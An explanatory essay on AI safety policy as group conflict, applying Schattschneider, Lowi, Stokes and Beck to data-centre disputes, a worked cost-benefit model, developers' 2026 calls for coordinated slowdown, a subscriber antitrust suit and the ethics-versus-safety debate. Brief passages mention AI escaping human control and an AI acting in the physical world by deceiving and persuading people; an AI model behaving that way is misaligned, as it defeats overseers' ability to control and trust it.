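# Conflict between groups over AI safety rules, and how the framing of risk changes it

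## How conflict between groups gives rise to policy problems

Political scientists explain many public problems as conflicts between groups. One group wants something from government, another stands to lose if the first succeeds, and the problem persists because neither can settle the matter alone. Disputes over artificial intelligence often take this form, including those over where companies may build data centres for AI and whether they must test AI models before releasing them. The explanation does not suit every case, since some dangers threaten nearly everybody alike. The sides can also change when a danger is described in a new way, which can bring in people who had paid no attention or set old allies against each other.

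Kingston, Georgia, had such a dispute over a 350,000-square-foot data centre on 560 acres. City leaders approved the project in front of a packed and angry room, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Kingston data center*. The developer, Thor Equities of New York, expected the site to bring the city at least $2 million a year and 50 or more well-paid jobs. Mayor Michael McFarland said the city was in "dire straits" financially and called the project "a little blessing". Neighbours raised concerns about water, noise, the power grid and lost wildlife habitat. One, Mary Ann Townsend, said that families who had lived there for fifty years had suffered an injustice. A group of residents has consulted a lawyer and plans to sue.

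The mayor and the neighbours could have agreed on every figure and still disagreed about what the problem was. McFarland saw the data centre as the solution to an empty treasury, while Townsend saw it as a problem that refusing the permit would have solved.

A policy problem is a condition that people think government should change, together with an account of what causes it. A city's shortage of money becomes a policy problem when somebody argues that the city lacks a large taxpayer and that the council can admit one. An identifiable group is a set of people or organisations that an observer can name and that gains or loses together from a decision. The term covers the householders along the edge of the Kingston site but not "people who dislike change". A group's interest is whatever it stands to gain or lose, but this does not determine its members' opinions. WOWO's *Michigan township votes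 unanimously against proposed $10 billion data center* reports that when residents of Delhi Township in Michigan filled a meeting to oppose a data centre that might have cost more than $10 billion, some of them asked the trustees to wait for a formal proposal and doubted that the loudest opponents represented everyone.

Much of the argument in such disputes is over frames, which are descriptions of a problem that pick out a harm, a cause, someone responsible and a remedy. *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (Birkland, 2005) lists three stories people told about why the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled its oil off Alaska in 1989: an act of God, a drunk captain and government interference. Each story about the same spill leads to a different response. An act of God leaves nobody to punish, blaming a drunk captain supports stricter rules for crews, and blaming government interference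 supports fewer rules. The political scientist Deborah Stone, quoted in *Idea Emergence Agenda Change, and Learning* (Birkland, Camilleri and Warnement, 2014), described such disputes as fights about "the possibility of control and the assignment of responsibility".

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety rule is a legal duty meant to reduce severe harm from AI, for instance through testing, disclosure, liability, approval before release or a limit on capability. A zoning decision about a data centre is not a safety rule, although some of the objections at Delhi concerned the wider consequences of AI as well as the noise and the view. The disagreement in Kingston closely resembles disagreement over a duty to test models before release. People who fear a dangerous model see untested release as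 the problem and the duty as the solution, while a developer that expects months of delay may see the duty as the problem and offer voluntary testing instead.

### The scope of conflict

Who wins such a dispute depends partly on who is in it. The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider built a theory of politics on that observation. *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (Schattschneider, 1957) illustrates it with a fight between Tom and Dick, which changes if Harry steps in, whatever he then does. The scope of a conflict is how many people are drawn into it and who they are. Newcomers hardly ever divide in the same proportion as the original contestants, so a change of scope nearly always changes the balance between the sides.

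The losing side in a dispute has a reason to bring in more people. Suppose a council of five favours a project by four votes to one. The dissenter gains nothing by asking the same five people to vote again, but if the question goes to 1,000 residents, the original three-vote margin hardly matters and the dissenter has a chance. The majority has the opposite incentive, since it has already won and every extra participant is a risk. The level of government matters for the same reason. Wikisum's *Schattschneider*, a set of student notes, includes an example from Schattschneider's 1960 book *The Semisovereign People* about a village of 1,000 people in a state of 3.5 million. A dispute that moves from the village to the state has 3,500 times as many potential participants.

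Schattschneider called keeping a conflict small "privatization" and enlarging it "socialization". People who want to keep a conflict small appeal to privacy, free enterprise or local control, while those who want to enlarge it appeal to equality and justice and, above all, turn to public authority. In his account, lobbying begins when the losers of a private conflict find their position intolerable and ask government for relief.

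An Alabama case partly follows this pattern. A mayor there signed a non-disclosure agreement in connection with a $14.5 billion data centre, which is a direct way to keep a conflict small. He later lost office. Marketplace's *Alabama residents weigh fighting or fleeing new data center* (2026) reports that the new mayor asked the developer, QTS, to pause construction and meet, but QTS postponed the meeting and kept working. Residents had enlarged the conflict, but trees were still being cut down.

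A larger audience does not always side with the critics. In Harwood, North Dakota, a proposed amendment would have required large developments, including data centres, to undergo an independent technical review and a public hearing before the city could approve them. Voters rejected it in November 2026 by 325 to 105, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026). The vote is weaker evidence of enthusiasm for data centres than the headline suggests. The amendment would not have affected the project the city had already cleared, and the mayor, who opposed the amendment, resisted reading the result as a simple referendum on data centres. The result is still consistent with Schattschneider, who claims only that changing the scope of a conflict changes the balance between the sides, so a losing side that draws in more people risks losing anyway.

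People can also change a conflict without adding anyone to it. Schattschneider (1960), in *The Displacement of Conflicts*, a chapter of the same book, imagines a circle of people divided by a line. If the line is turned, some former enemies end up on the same side and some friends on opposite sides. Suppose the Kingston question were whether the city should pay its own way. Taxpayers who live far from the site would probably side with the developer. If the question were instead whether a New York company should reshape a Georgia town, some of the same taxpayers might side with the neighbours. This is why Schattschneider wrote that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". Frames fit into the theory here, because reframing a problem means proposing a different line.

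An old division between groups does not easily give way to a new one. People cannot fight along both at once, so the conflicts compete. Schattschneider thought a faction had less to fear from its declared opponents than from a bigger, irrelevant conflict that captured the public's attention. He offered these ideas as a way of looking at politics and said that a point of view cannot be proved, so anyone who applies them to AI has to derive predictions that could turn out wrong.

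### Policy arenas

Theodore Lowi, another American political scientist, thought that the kind of decision at stake largely determines the kind of conflict over it. In *American Business, Public Policy, Case-Studies, and Political Theory*, Lowi (1964) argues that people's relations with one another depend on what they expect to gain from those relations, and that in politics these expectations depend on what government does. Each type of policy should therefore produce its own type of politics. A policy arena is the setting in which people fight over a given kind of decision, with its usual participants and rules.

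Schattschneider's early work on the American tariff of 1930 found that each industry obtained its own protection and left the others alone. Later students of trade policy found something much closer to open conflict. Lowi explained the difference by arguing that the tariff of 1930 and the trade law of 1962 were different types of policy, so neither could serve as a model of politics in general.

Distributive policy hands out benefits in small, separate units, and no recipient visibly gains at another's expense. Its politics tends to be quiet because everyone with a claim can get something. In one AI example, a regional development agency spent years preparing the 423-acre Delhi site for industry with a $6.5 million state grant, long before the packed meeting.

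Regulatory policy applies a general rule that restrains some people for the sake of others. Organised groups confront each other directly over it, and their alliances shift from one issue to the next. An example is a requirement that all frontier developers test models before release. Redistributive policy moves money or power between broad classes of people, and it divides them into large, lasting, ideological sides. An example would be a tax on AI profits that funds an income for workers displaced by automation.

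Textbooks still teach the scheme. According to one from Maricopa Community Colleges, which adds a fourth category called constituent policy, the types adequately describe most of what governments do. Researchers who have tried to apply the types have been less comfortable with them. *Comment on Theodore J. Lowi's 'The State in Politics'* reports that one scholar admitted to never being able to decide where one category ends and the next begins, partly because older agencies seemed to administer several types of policy at once.

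That is a weakness for classifying all of AI policy under one heading, but it matters less if the analyst classifies single decisions. At Delhi the state grant was distributive, while the township's 12-month moratorium on data centres was regulatory, and both concerned the same fields. The developers tried to move the dispute from the regulatory arena to the distributive one by proposing a $20 million community benefits agreement and discussing rooftop panels and batteries that they said could halve participating households' energy bills. These benefits could be divided among recipients, but the people being offered them were arguing about whether the project should exist at all. The trustees voted 6–0 against the project three days after its announcement.

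### Policies with and without publics

Schattschneider and Lowi both assume that groups will fight over a policy. *Reconsidering Policy Design* (May, 1991) considers what happens when none do. May places policies on a continuum from those with an active policy public, meaning organised groups that follow the issue and act on it, to those with no public. He argues that the two ends pose different challenges for design and implementation and offer different opportunities to learn from results.

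Birkland's example of a policy without a public is protection against natural disasters. The subject is technical, especially for earthquakes, and Birkland and colleagues observe that technical policies usually stay within specialist communities, where groups do not mobilise. Specialists can achieve a good deal by themselves. American seismologists founded a society in 1906, and structural engineers later became influential too. With allies such as Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, they kept earthquakes on the agenda and obtained a national hazard reduction law in 1977. Hurricanes had a smaller professional community, and a federal programme on wind hazards came only in 2004. Birkland also notes that protection from earthquakes relies on engineering, while protection from hurricanes relies on limits to land use, which people dislike. This difference may explain part of the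 gap.

The lack of public involvement matters most after a law is passed. A few experts can write a coherent rule because hardly anyone demands exceptions, but officials can then neglect the rule without drawing many complaints. PreventionWeb suggests that San Francisco's disaster prevention is weak partly because the public demands little of it. Legislators hear little from voters about earthquakes and turn to other matters, and the limited evidence suggests that voters reward spending on disaster relief more than spending on prevention.

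When an issue has an active public, the difficulty comes earlier. Each organised group bargains over thresholds and exemptions, so the final text may not fit any group's theory of the problem. Afterwards the same groups watch the agency, complain and sue, which can delay a rule but also makes it hard to neglect. In AI, a technical standard for measuring a model's dangerous abilities could go through years of committee work without attracting an active public, whereas the Delhi data centre had one within three days.

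### Interests that never organise

The main objection to explaining policy by groups is that it counts only the people who take part. *Political Opportunity and the Rise and Decline of Interest Group Sectors* summarises the critics' argument that some groups lack access to the political arena and the resources to organise, and that some lack even the political awareness to frame a demand. Pluralists thought that competition among groups represented society tolerably well, but Schattschneider himself doubted it, saying that the chorus in the pluralists' heaven "sings with a strong upper-class accent". He added that institutions organise some issues into politics and others out of it.

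Lobbying records support his claim. Baumgartner and Leech (2000), in *Where is the Public in Public Policy?*, sampled 142 issues from the reports that Washington lobbyists filed for the second half of 1996. The busiest 5 per cent of issues attracted 40 per cent of the lobbying, and the busier half attracted 97 per cent. On the 32 issues with only one or two organisations, they counted 17 businesses, one citizen group and no unions. "General Motors often lobbies alone; the Sierra Club, almost never", they wrote. The exclusion is greatest on these very quiet issues. Citizen groups made up 13 per cent of the organisations on issues with three to ten participants, compared with 8 per cent on the most crowded issues. Quiet issues are probably also more common than the sample suggests, because an issue that more lobbyists mentioned was more likely to be sampled.

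The concepts of scope and publics best answer the objection, because both direct attention to absent people. An analyst who asks about scope has to count the bystanders and ask who benefits when they stay out. Schattschneider thought the surest way to restrain a conflict was to provide no arena for it, or no public agency with power to act. So when nobody seems to be arguing over an AI risk, it is worth finding out whether any public body would have the power to settle a dispute about it.

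The reply is incomplete because groups can be silent when they are content, unaware or excluded, and neither concept can be used to distinguish these cases. The practical safeguard is to list the groups a decision affects before looking at who attended the hearing.

### The steps of an analysis

1. Ask whether the risk, and the cost of reducing it, falls on some people more than others or on everyone alike.
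2. Name the groups that would gain or lose from the proposed rule, including the silent ones, and predict which of them will organise.
3. Compare the prediction with records of lobbying, election spending and local protest.
4. Where legislators have fought over a bill, find out who supported and opposed each draft, and whether a redraft changed anyone's position.
5. Write down the frame that each side uses, and note who joins, leaves or changes sides when the frame changes.
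6. Treat advice about effective messages as a claim, and look for experiments on whether the message raises concern, prompts action or divides people.
7. When someone predicts that a common threat will unite people, look also for signs that they are choosing someone to blame.
8. Where the opposing sides are governments, repeat the analysis with states in place of domestic groups.

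## Deciding whether an AI risk is a group conflict or a shared danger

Opposed interests are only one possible reason a proposed AI safety rule isn't adopted. The groups involved may want the same thing but fail to coordinate, or they may disagree about how dangerous AI is. Or hardly anyone may have organised to ask for the rule.

A dispute comes from opposed interests if it would continue even after the sides agreed on the facts, as it would have in Kingston. In a cooperation problem, every party would accept a restraint that bound all of them, but none will accept it alone. The sign of this is a company offering to slow down if its rivals do. In a disagreement about facts, the sides estimate the danger differently, and a side that came to share the other's estimate would change its position. The signs that a risk has no organised public are that few people testify, few lobbyists take an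 interest, and a proposal fails without anyone having opposed it.

Factual disagreements, cooperation problems and conflicts of interest need different remedies. More research can settle a disagreement about facts, but it won't win over a company that already accepts the evidence and would lose money under the rule. A law that binds every company can solve a cooperation problem, but when groups have opposed interests, the same law decides who loses. Many disputes combine these problems, so it helps to ask what the groups would still be fighting over if everyone held the same beliefs.

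### Shared aims and unequal costs

In *Spatial Models of Party Competition*, the American political scientist Donald Stokes (1963) drew a useful distinction between position issues and valence issues. People want different things on position issues, such as more or less government intervention in the economy. On valence issues nearly everyone wants the same thing, such as prosperity or honest government, and parties compete over who can deliver it. Stokes was criticising the common picture of parties moving along a line from left to right in search of voters. He thought it fitted the evidence very poorly, though it suits position issues.

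Preventing AI from killing everyone is close to a pure valence issue. But people take different positions on the safety rules meant to achieve it, including how strict they should be, who should enforce them and who should pay. A minister can truthfully say that everybody wants safe AI and still face a bitter fight over a testing law. Stokes noticed that parties can use their names to exploit the difference between two dimensions of political conflict. Norway's agrarian party, for example, called itself the "Center" party, a name neutral between left and right, and so invited voters to ignore that division and support the party's own cause. Campaigners who present one licensing scheme as a matter of human survival similarly invite people to ignore their differences over regulation and support the scheme.

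The German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued in *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution* (1986) that some dangers do not divide people as wealth does, writing that "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic". People with and without property can fight over it, but people who breathe poisoned air take nothing from those who do not, and the unaffected may be next. Beck added that such risks eventually reach the people who profit from them, which he called the boomerang effect. Intensive farming, for example, wears out the soil it depends on, and a nuclear war would destroy the aggressor too. The same reasoning applies to warnings of human extinction from AI, in which developers would die with everyone else. These warnings use a common-danger frame, in which AI threatens everyone alike.

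Beck thought that many modern risks fall more heavily on the poor, writing that "wealth accumulates at the top, risks at the bottom". Cheap housing stands near factories, and companies had moved hazardous plants to poor countries. He also attacked officials for using average lead exposure to reassure people. He compared this to saying that two men have eaten one apple each on average when one man has eaten both. The title of a later German paper, *Not ist hierarchisch, Smog ist demokratisch" oder "Umweltbelastungen sind sozial ungleich verteilt"?*, contrasts his claim that smog is democratic with the claim from environmental justice research that environmental burdens fall unequally.

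One of Beck's examples shows why even an evenly spread danger may not unite people. Health resort owners had good reason to want cleaner air, because smog drives visitors away. Yet they had lobbied against setting standards, apparently because a published smog reading would have driven customers away sooner than the smog itself. An analyst therefore has to ask separately who faces the danger and who bears the burden of reducing it.

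People also bring habitual assumptions to such disputes. Scott Alexander's 2018 Slate Star Codex blog post *Conflict Vs. Mistake* describes two of them. Mistake theorists see politics as medicine, with doctors arguing in good faith about how to treat a patient, so they value debate and expertise. Conflict theorists see it as war between blocs, so they value unity and power. They think debate matters little, as when an employee asks the boss for a raise. If a developer opposes a safety bill, a mistake theorist will suppose that the company has misjudged the risk, while a conflict theorist will suppose that it is protecting its revenue. Alexander tentatively found the mistake view more useful, though he was less confident of this than before, and he allowed that both views could be partly true.

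Alexander's readers found cases that fit both the conflict and mistake views. In one of his caricatures, a hired expert uses a glossy presentation to persuade the public that feeding the poor would set off a volcano. A reader quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018) replied that the people who believe the presentation are mistaken, and that reason and debate could win them over. In this case, one group's pursuit of its interests led another group into factual error. Other readers asked whether public choice theory, the economic study of politics that Alexander had associated with the mistake view, itself assumes conflict between special interests (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2018). The distinction is more useful for examining a single dispute than for sorting people.

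### A worked example

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that a group favours a safety rule when the expected benefit to it exceeds the cost to it:

p × r × L > c

p is the chance of a catastrophe, r is the share of that risk the rule removes, L is the group's loss in a catastrophe, and c is the rule's cost to the group. A catastrophe would kill everyone, so L is 1,000 for every group. A rule that binds every developer halves the risk, so r is 0.5. The cost c is 1 for the public, from later or more expensive products, and 20 for a frontier developer.

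If p is 2 per cent, the rule is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10 to each of them. The public favours it because 10 is more than its cost of 1, and the developer opposes it because 10 is less than its cost of 20. They hold the same beliefs and face the same loss, so neither is mistaken or indifferent to the catastrophe. Their interests are opposed because the rule costs the developer more.

If p is 10 per cent, the rule is worth 50, and the developer now favours it too. If the developer stopped alone, rivals would carry on, so r would fall to 0.1 and the benefit to 10, which is less than the 20 the developer would give up. The developer will therefore refuse to stop alone, but will ask for a law that makes everybody stop.

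| Chance of catastrophe | Value of a binding rule | Value of restraint alone | Public (cost 1) | Developer (cost 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 2 | Favours the rule | Opposes both |
| 10% | 50 | 10 | Favours the rule | Favours the rule, not restraint alone |
| 25% | 125 | 25 | Favours the rule | Favours both |

Each group changes its mind when p equals c ÷ (r × L). The public wants the rule once p passes 0.2 per cent. The developer wants it above 4 per cent, but would stop even if its rivals did not only above 20 per cent. Between 0.2 and 4 per cent, the public and the developer have opposed interests. Between 4 and 20 per cent, the developer has a cooperation problem with its rivals. The costs and the size of the loss are the same in both ranges.

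The groups disagree about facts when they put different values on p. Suppose the public believes p is 10 per cent and the developer believes it is 2 per cent. Recalculating the developer's position with the public's estimate shows whether belief is the obstacle. At 10 per cent the developer changes sides, so evidence could settle this dispute. If the public's estimate were 3 per cent, the developer would remain opposed even after adopting it.

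Groups with opposed interests may also be able to strike a bargain. At 3 per cent the rule is worth 15 to each group, so the public, treated as one party, gains 14 and the developer loses 5. If the public paid the developer an amount between 5 and 14, perhaps by funding the tests, both would be better off with the rule than without it.

Two of the assumptions are doubtful. Developers who expect AI to cure diseases will see delay as a serious loss to everyone, which raises c for the public as well. The value of c can also be negative, because a rule that burdens a company's rivals more than the company itself may earn it money. The company would then favour the rule even if p were zero, so a developer's support for regulation is weak evidence of what it believes about the danger.

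### The developers' calls for agreed limits

In 2026 leading developers began to describe their situation as a cooperation problem. In July senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked government to support a global effort, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

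On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports the argument that common standards would let companies be cautious without losing ground to rivals. OpenAI also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

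A developer that put the risk at 10 per cent in the worked example would say much the same, but one that put it at 2 per cent and wanted to look responsible might too, since a conditional offer commits a developer to nothing until the others accept. Developers' conduct is better evidence. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", and that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

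Both companies thus acted alone in a way that the example would lead us to expect only from a developer with a much higher estimate of the risk. A pause of some weeks is a far smaller sacrifice than a lasting limit, which may be explanation enough. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that TechCrunch connected OpenAI's pause with a series of security incidents, whereas Anthropic said its delay was unrelated to any such incidents. A company that stops to repair its own security keeps much of the benefit, so OpenAI's pause is weak evidence that it would make a large sacrifice for everyone else's sake.

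A binding agreement also needs a way to check who has kept to it, but the November proposal has little detail on this. InfoCom points out that it does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. OpenAI wants to base the limits largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published because they come from its internal code.

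Even when everyone says they want an agreement, their interests could conflict again over which measure the limits should use. A perplexity limit, for example, would restrict a laboratory less if its models had improved mostly through step-by-step reasoning than if they had improved mostly through better prediction. Few people outside the laboratories are likely to follow that argument, so there may also be no organised public involved in choosing the measure, even though the limits are supposed to protect everyone.

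People also disagree about the facts. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The article also reports objections from Chinese state media based on rivalry between the US and China. For someone who puts p at zero, no burdensome rule is worth having, however many companies would join.

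### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's September essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them in a federal court in California. They allege that the executives' statements amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, and that a slowdown would give subscribers less for their money. Their lawyers want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. These customers had no obvious shared dispute with the companies over safety until the companies proposed a joint response to a danger they said everyone faced.

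The plaintiffs do not dispute that AI is dangerous. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that it "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs object to the companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". Huamani writes that they do not object to a company slowing down by itself, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they are not against the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

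In the worked example's terms, the plaintiffs dispute r and c but not p. They think a private pact would do little for safety and would cost subscribers something. This position is coherent, but the claim about safety runs into the cooperation problem. The complaint cites the July statement as an early sign of collusion, but the statement also explains why companies do not slow down one at a time. Regulation would address both the plaintiffs' complaint and the companies' fear of falling behind.

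Amodei had foreseen the legal difficulty and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation. There are grounds for antitrust suspicion here, since rivals who agree to hold back a product behave the same way whether they fear a catastrophe or want higher profits.

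The suit is weaker evidence about what subscribers want. Four people and their lawyers brought it, and most members of the class they hope to represent have probably never heard of it. Its emphasis on subscription value may also partly reflect antitrust law, which generally requires consumers who sue to show an economic injury.

### Whether extinction warnings serve the industry

Some critics think that the common-danger frame serves one side. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, contrasts AI companies with the tobacco executives who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence against smoking with calls for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do the reverse and emphasize future catastrophes. In 2023, when European politicians were negotiating the AI Act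 with discrimination and deepfakes in mind, the article argues, warnings of extinction made those harms look small and suggested that only the companies could control what they had built. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the warning in a speech and moments later praised American companies' voluntary rules. Some months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

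Kayser-Bril adds that the executives who signed a public letter in March 2023 calling for a pause did not pause. Insincere executives would be expected to do this, but so would a sincere developer who was willing to stop only if everyone else did. Kayser-Bril does not insist that there was a plot, and thinks it more likely that executives saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

*Anthropic Armageddon*, a right-wing opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, makes a different accusation, that Amodei's fears conveniently crush his competitors. Amodei had called for mandatory testing of advanced models in a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using fear as marketing. Kayser-Bril expects talk of extinction to keep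 binding rules away, whereas the Examiner's accusation requires strict rules that hurt other firms more than Anthropic. Either could be true of a particular proposal, and readers can check by looking at its thresholds and exemptions.

Amodei has more or less accepted that test. In an August exchange covered by Fortune (2026), he wrote that the effect of regulation depends on what it contains, although critics in Silicon Valley see all regulation as a gift to incumbents and people elsewhere see it as a check on corporate power. He said that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that disadvantage frontier companies. If it does, c is positive for Anthropic, and its support for the rules is somewhat better evidence that it believes in the danger.

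The charge does not require bad faith, because academics with no stake in a company can serve its interests by accident. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an appeal for calm between the rival camps of researchers, accepts that talk of existential risk helps companies recruit, attracts investors by implying that AI will be extremely powerful, and shapes regulation in companies' favour. But a profitable warning can still be true. The profit is a reason to check the warning more carefully, but it is not evidence of how high p is.

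There is some evidence that writing on extinction leaves out conflicts. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two academic databases in September 2024, found 233 records and read the 81 papers that met their criteria. Few of these discussed infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. However, the review covers only peer-reviewed papers, and the debate takes place mostly in blogs, books and commentaries. The developers' own 2026 statements focus on competition between companies.

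### The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

These suspicions had already divided the people who study AI's dangers. AI ethics researchers mainly study harms from existing systems, such as bias, surveillance and disinformation, while AI safety researchers mainly study the danger of powerful systems escaping human control. In its March 2023 letter, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many ethics researchers objected to both.

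Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), argued for putting present harms first, because legislatures can pass only so many laws a year and researchers and funders have limited attention. They thought a rogue superintelligence improbable, and noted that societies spend little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is improbable too. AI depends on people for power, chips and raw materials. It could do without people only after the whole supply chain had been automated, and each step towards that would give people a chance to intervene. The researchers also saw a direct clash between the remedies for the two kinds of risk, since limits on the open release of models might make a rogue system less likely but could hamper efforts to promote transparency and prevent monopolies.

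Writing from the safety side, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that a machine without robots could still act in the physical world by deceiving and persuading people, which would weaken the supply-chain argument. On attention, he replies that a warning about one danger may enlarge the audience for both. The few early studies, one of them an experiment, support this but don't settle it.

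Häggström, who says openly that his heart is on the safety side, looked for demands from each camp that the other be quiet, and reports that they come overwhelmingly from ethics researchers. But *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* records their complaints that safety researchers called their concerns dumb or less serious, and that companies which now invest heavily in AI safety had fired some ethics researchers for raising the alarm. The paper omits some references to protect individuals, so readers cannot check every instance.

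Most of this looks like a disagreement about facts. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* says the camps differ mainly in how likely they think uncontrollable AI is, and traces their quarrels over urgency, money and good faith to that difference. An ethics researcher who came to believe in a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe would presumably want something done about it. But some interests would still conflict. The camps compete for grants and for governments' attention. Beck's complaint about averages also applies, since algorithmic bias probably harms minorities most and a programme that puts extinction first would make them wait longest for relief.

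Häggström explicitly speculates that people who see every issue as a struggle between privileged and marginalised groups find it hard to take in a danger that would kill everyone. It seems at least as likely that people used to thinking about a danger to everyone may not notice when their remedy leaves some groups worse off.

The sides also depend on the question. Häggström adds a third camp, the accelerationists, who mainly fear that regulation will slow AI down, and notes that people have proposed every pairing of two camps against the third. When a public debate in June 2023 asked whether AI threatens human existence, the ethics researcher Melanie Mitchell and the accelerationist Yann LeCun argued together against two safety advocates. If the question is whether to restrain the companies, ethics and safety researchers belong on the same side. The ethics researcher Émile Torres groups safety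 with accelerationism because both grew out of the same futurist movements. Torres also expects safety advocates to rejoin the race to superintelligence once they believe they can control it.

Häggström favours an alliance between ethics and safety, and quotes a 2022 appeal by Alexander. Alexander wrote that the leading companies did not know how to control their AI systems, so neither the people who wanted less racist AI nor those who feared being killed by it could get what they wanted. This gives the two camps a common interest for as long as the companies lack control. If the companies gained it, the camps would have to decide who should instruct the systems, and Torres expects them to oppose each other on that question.

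## Listing the groups and predicting which will organise

The researchers who argue about AI's dangers are a small fraction of the people a safety rule affects. An analyst can find the others by starting with the companies that must obey the rule, then adding the firms that sell to them, buy from them or compete with them, the people the rule should protect, and those who would earn money from enforcing it. The table lists these groups for a rule that requires outside testing of the most capable models before release.

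| Group | What it could gain | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Public trust, and the same delay for their rivals | Testing costs, later sales, control over release |
| Smaller developers | Time to catch up, if the rule exempts them | Money and time, if it does not |
| Open-weight developers, whose models anyone can download | An advantage over closed rivals, if the rule exempts them | Freedom to publish, since nobody can recall a downloaded model |
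| Chip makers and investors | Less risk of an accident that turns the public against AI | Sales and returns, if development slows |
| Firms that use AI | Safer, better-documented products | Later or dearer models |
| Disrupted industries, whose business a new use of AI threatens | Time before AI competes with them | Little |
| Workers whose tasks AI can do | Time to prepare | Little |
| Workers who build data centres | Little | Jobs, if construction slows |
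| Artists | Little, unless the rule also covers training data | Little |
| Parents | Safer products for children, if the tests cover them | State child-safety laws, if a federal rule overrides them |
| Residents near data centres | Fewer projects, if demand falls | Local tax revenue |
| Safety organisations | The outcome they campaign for | Support for stricter measures, if people think the problem solved |
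| Testing organisations | Paying customers | Little |

These are hypotheses, and several depend on the size at which the rule begins to apply. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, treated a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. ArcaMax reports that the heavier duties began at $500 million. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A developer that gives its model away might never meet the revenue test, even if the model is dangerous.

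The AI industry is too broad to count as one group. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers in signing a voluntary accord on AI with President Trump in September 2026, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Chip exports could divide the signatories. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026) that the AI OVERWATCH Act, which a House committee advanced by 42 votes to 2 in January, would give Congress at least 30 days to block certain sales of chips to China. If sales were blocked, Nvidia would lose customers, while American developers might gain from their Chinese rivals' shortage of chips.

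It makes sense to list workers by occupation rather than by party. In early 2026, 30.1 per cent of Democrats used AI often at work, compared with 25 per cent of Republicans, but *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found that this gap was no longer statistically significant after controlling for education. The exception was fear of losing a job to AI, on which the parties did not differ measurably through 2025 but were 4.2 percentage points apart by early 2026, so party may become a better guide.

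The arrival of ChatGPT reduced advertised freelance writing and coding jobs by 21 per cent, and image generators reduced image-making jobs by 17 per cent. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) cite these figures in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* to argue that AI safety should cover livelihoods. They want developers to pay for training data through collective licences, which would matter far more to an illustrator than testing before release. Illustrators already know that AI affects their work, but most people who will lose a job to AI in five years' time do not know it yet, so they have little reason to join a group now.

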